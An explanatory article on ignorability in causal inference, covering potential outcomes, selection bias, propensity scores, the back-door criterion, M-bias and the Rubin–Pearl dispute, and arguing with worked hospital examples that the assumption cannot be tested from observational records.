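# Ignorability: identifying treatment effects from observational data when the assignment mechanism is unknown

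## What is a treatment effect, and why does it matter how treatment was assigned?

A treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes to an outcome, for example how much better or worse a patient fares with a drug than the same patient would have fared without it. A treatment can be a medicine, a job training programme, a smaller school class, or almost anything else that could be given to a person or withheld. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that tries to measure such effects, using data from two kinds of study. In a randomized experiment, the researcher assigns the treatment at random. In an observational study, people got the treatment or went without it for their own reasons or their doctor's, and the researcher studies the records afterwards.

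In observational records, people who got a treatment usually differ from people who did not, so a difference in their outcomes may not be due to the treatment. Ignorability is the standard assumption for dealing with this problem, and Ding and Li (2018), in *Causal Inference*, report that the vast majority of causal studies make it. Roughly, the assumption is that among people who look alike in the records, who got the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it.

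### Potential outcomes

A person with a headache can either take an aspirin or not. Y(1) is their condition an hour from now if they take it, and Y(0) is their condition if they don't, where 1 means no headache and 0 means a headache. These are the person's potential outcomes, and the effect of the aspirin on this person is Y(1) − Y(0). The effect is +1 if the aspirin cures a headache that would have lasted, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it prolongs a headache that would have gone away.

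Imbens and Rubin (2015) stress that this definition does not depend on what the person actually does. The two outcomes are also compared at the same moment. A before-and-after comparison is different because it can include relief that would have happened without treatment, as many headaches fade by themselves.

The person either takes the aspirin or doesn't, so we never see one of the two outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and saw two ways around it. One is to assume that nothing would have changed without the treatment. When you flick a light switch and the bulb comes on, you conclude that the switch caused it because you assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This assumption works well for laboratory equipment but badly for sick people, who can get better or worse without treatment.

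The other way is to average over a population. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), which equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). This equality matters because nobody can observe both outcomes in one person, but some people can provide information about the first mean and others about the second.

Drugs with very different effects on individuals can have the same ATE. Suppose 40 in every 100 patients recover without any drug. A drug that rescues 20 of the other 60 and harms nobody has an ATE of +0.20. So does a drug that rescues all 60 but stops the first 40 from recovering. In both cases, 60 in 100 recover with the drug and 40 in 100 without it, so even a flawless experiment could not tell the two drugs apart. As Ding and Li point out, the data contain no information about how the two potential outcomes are related within one person. The ATE compares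 giving everyone the drug with giving it to no one, and it may be a poor guide for an individual patient.

The framework began in agriculture, where Jerzy Neyman wrote down a version of it in a 1923 Polish paper, later translated into English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Every plot in a field has an unknown "potential yield" for each variety of crop, but a plot can grow only one variety at a time. Neyman imagined an urn for each variety, holding one ball per plot with the yield written on it. Drawing a ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others.

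Half a century later, Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) extended the approach beyond experiments, and Holland named the approach after Rubin. NHS England's *A Brief History on Conceptualising Causality* describes it as one of the most widely adopted approaches in applied statistics, econometrics and epidemiology.

### Two assumptions in the notation

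Writing just Y(1) and Y(0) for each person already takes two things for granted.

Consistency means that the treatment is one definite thing, so a treated person's recorded outcome is their Y(1) and an untreated person's is their Y(0). If half the aspirin tablets are old and weak, "aspirin" covers two treatments, and Y(1) has no single value. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, gives body mass index as a worse case. Diet, exercise and surgery all lower it but may affect lifespan quite differently, so "the effect of a lower body mass index" is not yet well defined.

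No interference means that one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people got the treatment. Vaccines are a standard example of a violation, because your neighbours' shots protect you too. Imbens and Rubin describe another in early AIDS drug trials, where many patients took some of their assigned drug and shared the rest with other patients, hoping that nobody would be left with only a placebo. Statisticians often combine the two assumptions under the name "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA. Justifying either one requires knowledge of the subject matter. Both are separate from ignorability, because either can fail even in a properly randomized study.

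### A thousand patients

For example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same illness. Before treatment, it recorded facts about each patient, such as age, sex and test results. These facts are called covariates, written X, and all 1,000 patients have the same values of X. Half of the patients took a drug.

| | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 500 | 300 | 0.60 |
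| Did not take it | 500 | 200 | 0.40 |

The raw difference is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. We assume consistency and no interference throughout. Each of the 1,000 patients has two potential outcomes, and the hospital has observed only one of them.

One of the missing quantities deserves a letter. Let q be the share of the 500 treated patients who would have recovered without the drug. Subtract q from the raw difference and add it back:

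0.60 − 0.40 = (0.60 − q) + (q − 0.40)

The first bracket is the effect of the drug on the people who took it. The second compares the two groups as they would have been with no drug at all, and its name is selection bias. In general notation, with T = 1 for the treated, T = 0 for the untreated and E for a mean:

E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T=1] + ( E[Y(0) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0] )

This is arithmetic, and it is true in every data set where consistency holds. The +0.20 is all effect if q is 0.40 and all bias if q is 0.60, in which case the drug did nothing for the people who took it. The hospital's table doesn't give q, so we can't tell from the table how much of the +0.20 is effect.

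The ATE also covers the 500 untreated patients, so calculating it requires a second unknown, r, the share of them who would have recovered with the drug. The effect on the treated is 0.60 − q, the effect on the untreated is r − 0.40, and the ATE is the average of the two because the groups are the same size. The raw difference of +0.20 equals the ATE if q is 0.40 and r is 0.60, that is, if each group would have recovered at the other's rate when given the other's treatment.

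### Where selection bias comes from

The usual source of bias is a confounder, a variable that affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Ding's textbook gives the example of two treatments for kidney stones. Overall, the first treatment succeeded in 78% of patients and the second in 83%. But the first treatment did better among patients with stones of similar size: it succeeded in 93% against 87% for small stones, and in 73% against 69% for large stones.

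The first treatment was better but looked worse because it was given more often to patients with large stones, who were harder to treat. Of those patients, 77% got it, compared with only 24% of patients with small stones.

Stone size was in the records, so an analyst could compare patients with stones of similar size. The 1,000 patients have identical records, so any confounder must be something that wasn't recorded. For example, a doctor may have noticed how a patient was breathing and never written it down. If doctors tended to give the drug to patients who looked likely to recover anyway, q is above 0.40 and the raw difference overstates the drug's effect. If they tended to give it to the sickest patients, q is below 0.40 and the raw difference understates the effect.

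This problem can arise even with the best possible doctor. Imbens and Rubin give a small invented example in which such a doctor has four patients. Each can have a drug or surgery, and the outcome is years of survival.

| Patient | With the drug, Y(0) | With surgery, Y(1) | Effect of surgery | Doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | +6 | Surgery |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 | Drug |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | +4 | Surgery |
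| 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 | Drug |
| Mean | 4 | 6 | +2 | |

Patients live two years longer on average with surgery than with the drug. Suppose the doctor knows the whole table and gives each patient the treatment under which they would live longer. The surgery patients then live 7 and 5 years, a mean of 6, and the drug patients live 6 and 8 years, a mean of 7. Anyone reading the records would conclude that surgery shortens life by a year.

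The decomposition explains why the difference in means is negative. Surgery added 5 years on average for the two patients who had it. But those two would have lived only 1 year each on the drug, compared with a mean of 7 years for the other two. Selection bias is therefore 1 − 7 = −6, and the difference in means is 5 − 6 = −1.

### What a coin flip does

The assignment mechanism is the process that determines who gets the treatment. In the hospital, it might be a doctor's judgment, a queue, a price, or a coin flip.

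Suppose that chance picks two of the four patients for surgery. There are six possible pairs, and they produce raw differences of −1, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5. The mean of these is 2, which is exactly the ATE. The doctor's choice is the pair with the lowest raw difference. A doctor who knows the table will pick that pair every time, while a lottery will pick it one time in six.

Adding more patients reduces chance differences between the groups, but not the bias from a doctor's judgment about whom to treat. Ding's textbook simulates 500 patients and a treatment that is harmful on average, with an effect of about −0.5. When a perfect doctor treated only the patients it would not hurt, the average outcome was 2.17 higher among the treated than the untreated. When a coin flip decided who was treated, it was 0.55 lower, close to the true effect.

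Assigning treatment by coin flip works because the result of the flip is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Apart from chance differences, the treated and untreated groups have the same mean Y(0), so selection bias is zero. They also have the same mean Y(1), so the average effect on the treated is the same as the average effect on everyone. This holds even if no one knows what the confounders are, because randomization balances unrecorded traits, such as breathing, as well as recorded ones, such as age. Matching the groups on recorded traits alone gives a much weaker guarantee.

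Unlike a coin flip, a doctor's judgment does not guarantee that treatment is unrelated to how patients would fare. If the doctor's reasons have nothing to do with how patients would fare, for example because the pharmacy ran out of the drug on alternate days, the assignment is as good as a coin flip, but it is hard to know whether this is the case.

How often patients got the drug doesn't show how it was assigned. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability of treatment for a person with recorded covariates x, and we can estimate it from the records. Here it is 500 out of 1,000, or 0.5, for every patient. It would be 0.5 whether the doctor flipped a fair coin for each patient or picked out the healthier-looking half of the ward.

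### More data, same question

Could a bigger hospital settle it? That depends on which kind of uncertainty is in play.

Estimation uses a finite sample to infer a quantity in the population. With 500 patients in each group, the usual formula gives the raw difference a standard error of about 0.03 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.26. With a million patients in total and the same recovery rates, the interval would narrow to 0.198 to 0.202.

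A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the assumptions, would determine its value. Formally, Ding's textbook requires that it can be written as a function of the distribution of the observed data. The raw difference is identified because it is the difference between two observed recovery rates. The ATE depends on q and r, which no number of extra patients would reveal, because each new patient is also missing one outcome. Identifying the ATE therefore requires some assumption about the assignment mechanism.

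Large samples can make this worse in practice because they look convincing. In their chapter *The Experimental Ideal*, Angrist and Pischke ask whether hospitals make people healthier, using a large American health survey from 2005. Respondents rated their own health from 1 for excellent to 5 for poor. The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. The hospital group therefore reported worse health by about 0.7 points, a gap some 59 times its standard error and far too large to be due to sampling error. People who go to hospital were mostly less healthy to begin with, so hardly anyone would conclude that hospitals do that much harm. Surveying another million people would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading gap.

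The drug's +0.20 is the same kind of number, though it looks more credible, mainly because it points in the direction everyone expects. The hospital knows who took the drug and who recovered, but not why those 500 patients took it and the other 500 did not, so +0.20 may not be the effect of the drug.

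## What does ignorability require?

The hospital's table is missing two numbers: q, the share of treated patients who would have recovered without the drug, and r, the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with it. Ignorability is an assumption strong enough to determine both. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) gives its standard statement and pairs it with a condition called overlap.

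Ignorability is the condition

(Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ T | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Take everyone who shares the same recorded covariates X. If someone told you both potential outcomes of one of these people, you would be no better at guessing whether that person got the treatment.

Overlap is the condition

0 < e(x) < 1 for every x

so that among people of every recorded kind, some get the treatment and some go without it. Rosenbaum and Rubin call the two conditions together strong ignorability. A well-run randomized trial satisfies both by design. In an observational study, an analyst can look for overlap in the records but has to assume ignorability.

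Ignorability requires only that the potential outcomes be unrelated to T. The observed outcome Y will still be associated with T if the drug works, because treated patients will recover more often.

The assumption has many names. Epidemiologists speak of unconfoundedness, exchangeability or no unmeasured confounding, and social scientists of selection on observables.

### From the assumptions to the ATE

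Start with the mean outcome if everyone got the treatment, E[Y(1)]. Three steps turn it into something an analyst can calculate from records.

1. E[Y(1)] = E{ E[Y(1) | X] }. Take the mean within each group of look-alikes, then average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the population. This is arithmetic and needs no assumption.
2. E{ E[Y(1) | X] } = E{ E[Y(1) | X, T=1] }. Within each group, the treated members stand in for the whole group. Ignorability allows this. The step also needs overlap, because a group with no treated members has no mean to put here.
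3. E{ E[Y(1) | X, T=1] } = E{ E[Y | X, T=1] }. By consistency, a treated person's recorded outcome is their Y(1).

The same steps with T=0 give E[Y(0)], and subtracting gives

ATE = E{ E[Y | X, T=1] − E[Y | X, T=0] }

In words, compare treated and untreated people who have the same X, then average those differences over everybody.

This differs from the raw difference because it compares the treatments on the same mix of patients. In the kidney-stone data, the raw success rates were 78% for the first treatment and 83% for the second. About half of the patients had small stones, so the two stone sizes get equal weight. The first treatment's success rates of 93% for small stones and 73% for large stones average to 83%, and the second's 87% and 69% average to 78%. After weighting, the first treatment is five points better instead of five points worse. This five-point advantage is its average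 effect if ignorability holds given stone size.

Inverse probability weighting gives the same estimate without calculating a mean for each group. Only 24% of the small-stone patients got the first treatment, so each of them counts as 1/0.24, or about 4.2 patients, representing themselves and about 3.2 similar patients who got the other treatment. A large-stone patient on the first treatment counts as 1/0.77, or about 1.3. Since T is 1 for the treated and 0 for everyone else, T·Y is the outcome for a treated person and zero otherwise.

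1. E[ T·Y / e(X) ] = E[ T·Y(1) / e(X) ], by consistency.
2. This equals E{ E[ T·Y(1) | X ] / e(X) }, by averaging within groups first. Overlap ensures that we never divide by zero.
3. This equals E{ E[T | X] · E[Y(1) | X] / e(X) }, by ignorability, because the mean of a product of two independent quantities is the product of their means.
4. E[T | X] is e(X) by definition, so the two cancel and leave E{ E[Y(1) | X] }, which is E[Y(1)].

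Untreated people get the weight 1/(1 − e(X)) instead, and the difference between the two weighted means is again the ATE.

The 1,000 patients share one value of X, so they form a single group, and the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. Weighting gives the same result. Because e(x) is 0.5, each recovery counts twice, so the 300 recoveries among the treated count as 600 out of 1,000, or 0.60, and the 200 among the untreated count as 400, or 0.40. If ignorability holds, the raw difference is therefore the ATE.

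### What the assumption fills in

Within a group of look-alikes, ignorability equates something we can see with something we can't. The untreated members' outcomes show the distribution of Y(0) among the untreated. Nobody sees the distribution of Y(0) among the treated. Ignorability means the two are the same:

distribution of Y(0) given T=1 and X=x = distribution of Y given T=0 and X=x

A corresponding equation sets the distribution of Y(1) among the untreated equal to the distribution of recorded outcomes among the treated. For the hospital, the equations are q = 0.40 and r = 0.60. One side of each equation is missing from every data set, so the records cannot confirm either equation.

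Overlap guarantees that treated and untreated patients each have similar patients in the other group. If the hospital never gives the drug to pregnant patients, there are no outcomes from treated pregnant patients for estimating how the untreated ones would have responded. An analyst then has to either leave pregnant patients out and estimate the average effect for everyone else, or extrapolate from patients who are not pregnant.

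### How much independence is enough?

Identifying the ATE requires less than full ignorability. The derivation above used ignorability only to equate means, so treated and untreated people with the same X need only have the same mean Y(1) and the same mean Y(0). *A First Course in Causal Inference* identifies the ATE from this mean form of the assumption alone. Identifying the average effect on the treated requires only equal mean Y(0), because the records already contain the treated group's Y(1). It also requires only the half of overlap that says every kind of person must sometimes go untreated.

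Questions about more than average effects need a stronger assumption than the mean form. Suppose that without the treatment, every treated patient would have lived five years, while half of the untreated lived one year and half lived nine. The mean of Y(0) is five years in both groups, so the mean form holds for Y(0). But if an analyst used the untreated group to estimate how many of the treated would have lived past six years without treatment, the estimate would be 50%, when the true figure is zero. Medians, survival rates and averages of a transformed outcome, such as the logarithm of income, require the weak form, in which Y(1) and Y(0) are each separately independent of T given X. When the outcome is binary, such as recovery or no recovery, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the two forms are the same.

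The strong form, which Rosenbaum and Rubin stated, requires the pair of potential outcomes to be jointly independent of T. The weak form can hold when the strong form does not. Suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of patient: those who recover either way, those who recover neither way, those the drug rescues and those it harms. A doctor gives the drug to exactly the patients whose outcome it changes, for better or worse. Half of the treated and half of the untreated would recover with the drug, and the same fractions would recover without it, so the weak form holds and comparing the groups gives the correct ATE of zero. The strong form fails because a patient's two potential outcomes together determine whether that patient gets the drug.

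It's hard to think of a real doctor like this. Ding's textbook treats the difference between the weak and strong forms as a technicality, and it doesn't affect comparisons of averages, medians or survival rates. The textbook uses "strong ignorability" for joint independence alone, while Rosenbaum and Rubin's term also includes overlap.

### One number in place of many covariates

Comparing similar people is difficult when there are many covariates. Rubin (2008), in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, recalls a classic comparison of cigarette smokers with cigar and pipe smokers, in which the statistician William Cochran sorted men into nine age groups. This works for age alone, but 20 yes-or-no covariates produce more than a million groups, and many would contain only one person, with nobody to compare them to.

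Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that if ignorability and overlap hold given X, they also hold given the propensity score e(X), which is the probability of treatment given X. The analyst can therefore adjust for this one number instead of all of X. It is enough to compare treated and untreated people who had the same probability of treatment, even if they differ in age, sex and the other covariates in X.

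The reason is that, among people with the same score, the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of characteristics. Suppose a hospital treats 30% of its older men with mild symptoms and 30% of its younger women with severe ones. If there are 100 of each, the treated group has 30 men and 30 women, and the untreated group has 70 and 70. Both groups are half men and half women. The women may be much less likely to recover, but that lowers the recovery rate equally in both groups.

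The proof is short. Consider people who share a value of e(X), and ask how likely treatment is for those with particular potential outcomes:

P(T=1 | Y(1), Y(0), e(X)) = E{ P(T=1 | Y(1), Y(0), X) | Y(1), Y(0), e(X) }

Ignorability given X implies that the inner probability equals e(X), whatever the potential outcomes are. Its average among people with the same e(X) is therefore also e(X). So treatment is independent of the potential outcomes given the score e(X).

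Rosenbaum and Rubin call any summary of X that achieves this balance a balancing score. X is the most detailed balancing score and e(X) is the coarsest. Merging people with different values of e(X) brings the imbalance back, as when small-stone patients, who have a 24% chance of the first treatment, are pooled with large-stone patients, who have a 77% chance.

The theorem makes it easier to adjust for many covariates, but it doesn't remove bias from missing ones. Pearl (2008) pointed out in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score* that, in a large enough sample, adjusting for the score leaves exactly the same bias as adjusting for the covariates used to compute it. All 1,000 hospital patients have a score of 0.5, so grouping them by score doesn't change the estimate.

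### Which variables have to be in the records?

The natural answer is every confounder, but that is more than ignorability needs. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed a more exact answer using causal graphs, which are drawings with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Suppose the severity of the illness affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's recovery:

drug ← severity → recovery

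There is also an arrow from the drug to recovery, which is the effect we want. The route through severity is a back-door path, a path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. This path makes the drug and recovery be associated even if the drug has no effect. Comparing patients of equal severity blocks this path.

Now suppose the doctor never sees severity directly and decides only by a breathing score:

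drug ← breathing score ← severity → recovery

Comparing patients with the same breathing score blocks this path too, so the hospital does not need to record severity. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) describes the mirror image, in which a hidden common cause affects the outcome only through a variable that the researcher recorded. In both cases, adjusting for the recorded variable is enough to block the path, even though that variable is not a common cause of treatment and outcome.

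The general rule is the back-door criterion. As Bareinboim and Plečko (2025), in *On the Structural Basis of Conditional Ignorability*, state it, a set of covariates qualifies if

- it contains nothing that the treatment affects, directly or indirectly, and
- it blocks every back-door path between treatment and outcome.

Blocking depends on the direction of the arrows. Adjusting for a variable that passes influence along the path, such as severity or the breathing score, blocks the path. A variable with two arrows on the path pointing into it, such as C in A → C ← B, is a collider. The path is already blocked at C, and adjusting for C, or for something C affects, opens it.

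If a set of covariates meets the criterion, ignorability holds given that set, though *Covariate association eliminating weights* points out that ignorability can also hold given a set that doesn't meet it. The criterion is useful because it lets a researcher argue about one arrow at a time, which is much easier than arguing about the joint distribution of unobserved outcomes.

### How a longer list of covariates can do harm

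Both halves of the criterion rule out some variables, and the simplest are those the treatment affects. VanderWeele's example is the effect of exercise on heart disease. If exercise protects the heart partly by keeping weight down, comparing active and inactive people of the same weight removes part of the benefit from the estimate. But heavy people may also find it harder to exercise, which would make weight a confounder. If a survey measures weight and exercise at the same time, the analyst can't tell whether weight affected exercise or exercise affected weight. VanderWeele's remedy is to adjust for weight measured in an earlier year, which this year's exercise could not have affected.

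Colliders are less obvious. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) describes a garden sprinkler on a timer, which runs whether or not it rains. On a random day, we can't infer from the weather whether the sprinkler has been on. But if the grass is wet and the sky is clear, it probably has. Two unrelated causes become related once we know their common effect, the collider.

This can happen with a variable that researchers recorded long before treatment. The standard case is

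treatment ← U1 → C ← U2 → outcome

where U1 and U2 are unrecorded and unrelated. Drawn with C at the bottom in the middle, the graph looks like the letter M, so the resulting error has the name M-bias. Here the raw comparison is correct and adjusting for C spoils it.

Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, work through an extreme version with coins. U1 comes up 1 with probability 0.6, U2 with probability 0.4, and C records whether the two differ. People with U1 = 1 get the treatment 90% of the time and the others 10%. The treatment usually helps people with U2 = 0 and usually hurts people with U2 = 1. With these probabilities the ATE is +0.16, and so is the raw difference. Adjusting for C gives +0.06. (The article prints both numbers with a minus sign, but its own probabilities make them positive.)

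Among people whose coins differ, 95% of the treated have U1 = 1 and therefore U2 = 0, while 80% of the untreated have U2 = 1. The two groups now differ in U2, which affects the outcome, although they did not differ in it before we split the population by C. Ignorability holds here with no covariates but fails when we condition on C.

Researchers can cause the same problem by choosing whom to study, even if they adjust for nothing. Gorbach and colleagues describe a study of very premature birth and childhood diabetes that included only mothers without diabetes. A mother's social position may affect both her own diabetes and the chance of a premature birth, and her genes may affect both her own diabetes and her child's. Her diabetes is then a collider, and including only mothers without diabetes opens the path between premature birth and childhood diabetes.

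Instruments are a third kind of variable that can cause problems. An instrument affects who gets the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome, such as the pharmacy running out of the drug on alternate days. VanderWeele explains that if there is also a hidden confounder, adjusting for the instrument can make the bias worse. Roughly, the adjustment removes the harmless differences in who got the drug, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of the differences that remain.

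### The dispute between Rubin and Pearl

For a long time the usual advice was to adjust for every variable recorded before treatment. Paul Rosenbaum wrote in his textbook that there was "no reason to avoid adjustment" for any such variable, and Rubin gave similar advice. In 2008 Ian Shrier wrote to *Statistics in Medicine* to ask whether this could ever increase bias, citing the M-shaped graph. Pearl replied in a letter that it could, because treatment can be ignorable before the adjustment but not after it.

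Rubin replied that in Bayesian statistics we should condition on everything we observe, and that leaving covariates out is "nonscientific ad hockery" (quoted in Pearl 2009, *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*). He also thought M-bias was very rare, and compared it to balancing a cone on its point. Pearl answered that M-bias follows from the arrows in the causal graph, whatever their strength, so it doesn't require a delicate balance of numbers.

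Pearl took an example from Rubin's own work on tobacco litigation, where the first covariate listed was whether a person wore a seat belt. Wearing a seat belt doesn't cause smoking or lung disease, but it may reflect a person's attitude to social norms, which could affect smoking, and their attitude to health, which could affect lung disease. If those two attitudes are unrelated, seat-belt use is the C in the graph above.

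Gelman, a former student of Rubin, took a view closer to Rubin's in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (2009). He preferred to control for every available pre-treatment variable and then model whatever problems remained. He argued that nothing in social science is ever exactly zero, so the perfectly unrelated causes that M-bias requires hardly exist.

Pearl was right that adjustment can do harm, as the coin example proves, but the harm can be small. Ding and Miratrix calculated the bias for linear models in which every variable has a standard deviation of 1 and the treatment has no effect. If each arrow in the M has a strength of 0.2, adjusting for C creates a bias of 0.0016. At a strength of 0.3, the bias is 0.0082. The bias is roughly the product of four correlations, so it is small unless they are all large.

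Adjustment also tends to be better when the structure departs slightly from the perfect M. If C affects both treatment and outcome, and all the arrows have strength 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and 0.0017 with it. In the seat-belt example, Ding and Miratrix doubt that the two attitudes are unrelated, because income and family background probably shape both. Attitudes to health probably also affect smoking directly. With either departure from the M, adjusting for seat-belt use usually reduces bias.

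These results are reassuring about linear relationships of moderate strength. They don't cover cases like the coins, where the relationships are strong and far from linear, and where adjustment removed more than half of the true effect.

*A Bayesian Solution to the M-Bias Problem* (Rohde, 2019) answers the Bayesian part of the dispute. It conditions on all the variables, as Rubin advised, and reaches the same result as Pearl. Using C as information in a full model of how the data arose is different from comparing people who have the same C, and Rubin's principle doesn't require that comparison, which is what Pearl objected to.

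For researchers who can't draw the whole graph, VanderWeele recommends adjusting for each pre-treatment covariate that causes the treatment, the outcome or both, leaving out known instruments, and including stand-ins for any unrecorded common cause. If some subset of the recorded covariates is enough for ignorability, then the set of all those that cause treatment or outcome is enough too. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives much the same advice. Under this rule, a researcher would adjust for seat-belt use only if they considered it a stand-in for a common cause, such as attitudes to health. Applying the rule still requires some knowledge of every variable, which the data alone won't provide.

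### Defending the assumption

Researchers often assume ignorability without defending it. Bareinboim and Plečko quote the biostatistician Marshall Joffe's remark that such assumptions are "usually made casually", mainly because they justify the available methods. They also quote the economist Guido Imbens, who thinks the assumption is so familiar that naming it is probably enough. In his view, researchers who know their setting gain little from a graph.

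Bareinboim and Plečko present two cases that look the same from a list of covariates. In both, one covariate shares a hidden cause with the treatment and another shares a hidden cause with the outcome. Ignorability holds if the two covariates are unrelated but fails if they also share a hidden cause with each other, and in a simulation of the second case the estimated effect had the wrong sign. With five covariates there are more than a million possible patterns of such links, so reading through a list of covariates is a poor way to judge ignorability. A researcher doesn't have to consider every pattern, though, because knowing how treatment decisions were made can rule out most of them.

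Rubin recommends finding out how people came to get the treatment. An analyst should think of the records as coming from a randomized experiment whose rules have been lost, and try to reconstruct those rules by asking who made the decisions, what they knew at the time, and whether they all followed roughly the same rule. If the records lack something important that the decision makers knew, Rubin usually advises looking for other data. The analyst should settle all this before seeing any outcomes, so that the results can't influence the choice of method.

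Rubin describes how the GAO, an auditing agency of the US Congress, did this for breast cancer surgery. It wanted to compare removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour, using about 5,000 cases from a national cancer database. Physicians told its staff that the surgeon and the patient usually made the choice together, sometimes with her family. The staff then listed about twenty factors in the decision, including the size of the tumour and the woman's age, marital status and region, and found that the database had all of them. They also judged that doctors and patients around the country used this information in much the same way. In hindsight, Rubin would have examined that judgment more seriously.

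This is a much better argument than a long list of covariates with no explanation. It still depends on the physicians having mentioned everything that affected the choice.

Anyone who defends ignorability this way must also explain why two patients with the same records got different treatments. If the doctor had followed a fixed rule based only on recorded facts, both would have been treated alike, and overlap would fail. So something outside the records made the difference, and ignorability requires that it was unrelated to how the patients would fare.

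Economists often doubt that ignorability holds when people choose their own treatment. Rubin traces the idea to a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy, in which each person picks the option that will be best for them. James Heckman, who won a Nobel prize for work on selection bias, has long objected that people act on information the analyst doesn't have. Someone deciding whether to join a training programme knows how motivated they are and what other job offers they have. Motivation and job offers affect what the person would earn with and without the programme, but are rarely in the data.

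For example, suppose the hospital's 1,000 patients chose for themselves and had a good sense of how the drug would affect them. The 500 who took it could consist of 200 who recovered because of it, 100 who would have recovered either way and 200 who would have failed to recover either way. The 500 who refused it could consist of 100 who recovered but would not have on the drug, 100 who would have recovered either way and 300 who would have failed to recover either way.

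The hospital's table would be unchanged, with recovery rates of 0.60 and 0.40, but q and r would both be 0.20. The drug would have raised the recovery rate by 0.40 among people who took it and lowered it by 0.20 among those who refused. The ATE would be +0.10, half the 0.20 difference in the table.

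## Why can ignorability not be tested with the data it is applied to?

The patients who chose for themselves produced the same table as a hospital in which ignorability holds, although the ATE was +0.10 in one case and +0.20 in the other. No analysis of the table could have told the two cases apart. The same problem arises with any set of records, because a world in which ignorability holds could have produced them, and so could many worlds in which it fails.

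### Two worlds with the same records

In the lottery world, a coin flip decided which 500 patients got the drug, so the treated and untreated groups contain the same mix of people, apart from chance differences. Suppose each group has 120 patients who would recover with or without the drug, 180 who would recover only with it, 80 who would recover only without it, and 120 who would not recover either way. Then 120 + 180 = 300 patients recover in the treated group and 120 + 80 = 200 in the untreated group. Ignorability holds, and the ATE is (180 − 80)/500 = +0.20.

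In the hidden-severity world, a doctor decided who got the drug. Half of the patients were mild cases and half were severe. The doctor could tell which were which from their breathing but never wrote it down, and gave the drug to 400 of the mild cases and 100 of the severe ones. The drug lowered the chance of recovery from 0.8 to 0.7 for a mild case and from 0.3 to 0.2 for a severe one.

| | Patients | Recovered | Would have recovered under the other treatment |
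|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, took the drug | 400 | 280 | 320 |
| Severe, took the drug | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Mild, did not take it | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Severe, did not take it | 400 | 120 | 80 |

Again 280 + 20 = 300 of the treated recover, and 80 + 120 = 200 of the untreated. But q, the share of the treated who would have recovered without the drug, is now 350/500 = 0.70, and r, the share of the untreated who would have recovered with it, is 150/500 = 0.30. The effect is −0.10 in both groups (0.60 − 0.70 for the treated and 0.30 − 0.40 for the untreated). Adding the selection bias of +0.30 gives a raw difference of +0.20.

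The hospital's records list each patient's covariates, treatment and outcome, and both worlds reproduce the original table exactly. Any calculation that uses only these records, whether a regression, a significance test or a machine-learning model, must therefore give the same result in both worlds.

The worlds do differ in the true assignment probability, which is the probability of treatment given everything relevant, recorded or not. It is 0.5 for everyone in the lottery world, but 0.8 for mild cases and 0.2 for severe ones in the hidden-severity world. The hospital can estimate only the propensity score, which averages over mild and severe cases and is 0.5 in both worlds.

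### A recipe that fits any data

We get the numbers in the lottery world by filling in the missing outcomes for each group of people with the same X. This method works for any data set with overlap.

1. Keep every recorded outcome, as Y(1) for a treated person and Y(0) for an untreated one.
2. Give each treated person a Y(0) drawn at random from the recorded outcomes of the untreated people in the group.
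3. Give each untreated person a Y(1) drawn at random from the recorded outcomes of the treated people in the group.

Under step 2, 40% of the treated patients in the hospital would have recovered without the drug. This means that 120 of the 300 who recovered would have done so anyway, and that the drug harmed 80 of the 200 who did not recover.

After these steps, for any two outcomes a and b,

P(Y(1)=a, Y(0)=b | T, X=x) = P(Y=a | T=1, X=x) · P(Y=b | T=0, X=x)

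The right-hand side is the same for treated and untreated people, so the pair of potential outcomes is independent of treatment given X, which is ignorability in its strong form. The recipe never changes a recorded outcome, so it fits the data perfectly.

An analyst can also fill in the outcomes so that ignorability fails. If the analyst draws a recovery for 70% of the treated patients in step 2, the result is the q of the hidden-severity world. Any other share from 0% to 100% would fit the records equally well.

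Every distribution of records can arise with ignorability holding. So if any test based on the records has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when ignorability holds, it has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm on every distribution, including those that come from severe confounding. Such a test detects confounding no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

Gill and Robins (2001), in *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data*, proved a version of this for treatments that doctors adjust over time. In their example, AIDS patients get a dose of the drug AZT. Doctors later measure the oxygen in each patient's blood, choose a dose of a second drug based on it, and then record whether the patient survived. The assumption is that each dose, given the patient's record so far, is unrelated to how the patient would fare under any given treatment plan. Gill and Robins showed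 that, for any joint distribution of doses, oxygen levels and survival, one can add potential outcomes that satisfy the assumption. They describe such assumptions as "for free", or harmless.

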